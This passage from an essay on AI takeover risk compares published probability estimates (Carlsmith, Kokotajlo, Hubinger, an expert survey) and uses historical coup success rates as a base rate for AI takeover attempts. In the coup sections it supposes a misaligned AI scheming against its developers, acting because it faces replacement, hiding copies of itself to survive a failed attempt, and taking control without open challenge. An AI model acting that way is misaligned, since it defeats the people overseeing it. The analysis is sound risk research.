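Halving the 40% would lower the final estimate from 5.1% to 2.6%. That change is smaller than the variation in Carlsmith's own central estimate, which he said moved between about 1% and 10% depending on his mood and what he was thinking about. When he tried low and high values for all the claims, the result ranged from about 1% to 40%.

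He also warned that this method can make the answer too low, because people may be reluctant to put any single step close to 100% and may not fully imagine a world where the earlier steps had come true. He checked this with a version that has only three steps, which gives 65% × 35% × 20%, or 4.6%. He doubted that this removed much of the bias, because he was used to thinking in terms of the original six. The three-factor split has the same weakness.

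In May 2022, Carlsmith raised his estimate to more than 10%, without giving new figures for the separate claims. If he had changed only the 40%, he would have had to raise it to more than 78%.

AI progress since then is a simpler reason to raise the estimate. By the end of 2026, companies are competing to sell AI agents that can do original mathematics and break into real computer systems, so the first two claims look close to settled. Setting both to 100% and leaving the rest unchanged gives 9.9%. Halving the 40% as well brings the total back to 4.9%, so in this calculation a fairly generous allowance for the symmetry reply would roughly cancel out five years of AI progress.

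In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (November 2025), Carlsmith put a "double-digit" probability on AI destroying the entire future of the human species. This latest figure is harder to compare because it has no end date and covers more than takeover attempts. His reasons are mostly about humanity's own try. The best plan he can see is to get lucky, or to have less capable AIs make rapid scientific progress on alignment, where people can't learn by trial and error from the failures that matter most. He says working through this plan in detail made him more pessimistic. These reasons don't require takeover to be easier for an AI than he thought in 2021.

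### What human coups can tell us

Coups are an obvious place to look for a success rate, because people have tried to seize power from other people many times. Powell and Thyne (2011), in *Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010*, checked 14 earlier lists against news reports and other records. They counted 457 attempts in 94 countries, of which 227 (49.7%) succeeded.

They define a coup attempt as an illegal and open attempt by the military or other members of the state's elite to remove the country's leader. They count it as successful if the plotters hold power for at least seven days. The Soviet plotters of 1991 failed by this standard because they removed Mikhail Gorbachev for only three days.

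A coup is often a critical try for the people behind it, and about half of coups succeed, so it isn't generally true that critical tries nearly always fail. But coups are much less of a first try than an AI takeover would be, because plotters can study hundreds of earlier coups and officers usually know their own army well.

Plotters also choose when to act. *Power Dynamics and Coup Attempts* argues that nobody would stage a coup without some assurance of success, because those who fail risk prison, exile or death, and their families sometimes suffer too. It reports 491 attempts since 1950, a period with more than 12,000 country-years (one country for one year), or about one attempt for every 25 country-years. The 50% figure applies to those chosen moments, and an officer who tried on a random day would presumably do much worse.

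For people who choose their moment and may die if they fail, a 50% success rate is surprisingly low. Some may act because they expect to lose their positions soon, like an AI facing replacement. Others may overestimate their support. In 1962, Senegal's prime minister, Mamadou Dia, attempted a coup and failed because he couldn't win enough support in the military. Plotters' chances could also vary widely. If half of the attempts had a 90% chance of success and the other half 10%, the overall rate would still be 50%.

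The success rate of coups has also changed a lot over time. Powell and Thyne found that 12 of the 18 attempts from 2003 to 2010 succeeded. Pew Research Center (2017), using a different count, reported that only a quarter of 24 attempts so far in the 2010s had succeeded, compared with well over half between 1946 and 1969. If the true rate had still been 50%, the chance of so few successes in 24 independent attempts would have been only about 1%, so something about the plotters or the governments had probably changed.

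The 50% figure might be too high for an AI. Powell and Thyne leave out plots that were discovered before anyone acted openly, partly because governments sometimes invent plots to justify repression. The earlier lists included 167 events without an open attempt to seize control, mostly plots and rumours. Counting these as failed attempts would lower the success rate to 36%, and many other plots probably never reached any list. The plotters were also part of the state they wanted to control, and some already commanded troops. They had to hold one country for a week, while an AI would have to keep control of the whole world permanently.

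But 50% might also be too low. Human plotters have to recruit other people, any of whom might report them, while copies of one AI might trust each other more easily. An AI could also survive a failed attempt by hiding copies of itself, and it might be much more capable than the people trying to stop it. Unlike coup plotters, it might never need to challenge anyone openly.

The record is most useful for an AI that is already deeply involved in running a company or government and is about as capable as the people around it. Even then, 50% would be a starting estimate of its chance of taking over that one organisation, and it would still have to take over everything else.

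### What current estimates measure

In a comment under Yudkowsky's essay, Kokotajlo estimates an 80% or 90% chance that racing companies will lose control of their AIs, mainly because the AIs scheme against them and take over. Kokotajlo compares the companies' plans to driving through a city at 80 miles an hour in fog, in an unfamiliar car, after a week of lessons. Kokotajlo's overall estimate of doom is lower, because countries might agree on good rules for AI development, but Kokotajlo gives no figure for it.

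This estimate is hard to reconcile with the symmetry reply. A product of probabilities can't be larger than any of its factors. If takeover were the only way to fail, an 80% chance of failure would require at least an 80% chance that AIs succeed once they start trying, counting all their attempts together. Someone who put that chance at 50% couldn't agree with Kokotajlo, however pessimistic they were about alignment. Kokotajlo mentions a few other ways to fail, so the limit isn't quite this strict.

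Evan Hubinger put the chance that AI "could kill all humans" at more than 10% in September 2026, after a colleague resigned from Anthropic over similar concerns (CBS News, *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*, 2026). This estimate of extinction risk covers the next ten years, and Hubinger considers the current risks low (Maxwell, *Anthropic Researcher Says There's 10% Chance of AI Killing 'All Humans'*, 2026). The Chinese technology outlet TMTPost adds that his main worry is superintelligence that arises when AIs repeatedly improve themselves.

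This figure differs from an estimate of takeover. It would include cases where an AI killed everyone without trying to take over, or killed everyone and then failed to keep itself running. It would leave out a takeover in which people survived but had no say in their future.

Surveys of experts also tend to combine several outcomes. When the research group AI Impacts surveyed AI researchers in late 2023, the median answer was a 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. Other respondents got a version that named people's inability to control AI as the cause, and their median was 10%. The second question is narrower, so its answer should have been no higher than the first. The change of wording apparently affected the estimate as much as doubling or halving the chance that a takeover succeeds would.

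None of these figures gives a separate estimate of the chance that a takeover attempt would succeed. Suppose two people both estimate a 10% chance of takeover. One thinks there is a 50% chance that an opportunity for takeover arises, a 60% chance that a misaligned AI then attempts it, and a 33% chance that the attempt succeeds. The other puts these at 14%, 80% and 90%. The first may already have allowed for an AI's inexperience, while the second may not have considered it. If the symmetry reply persuaded the second person to lower the 90% to 45% and change nothing else, their overall estimate would fall to 5%, while the first person might have no reason to change theirs.
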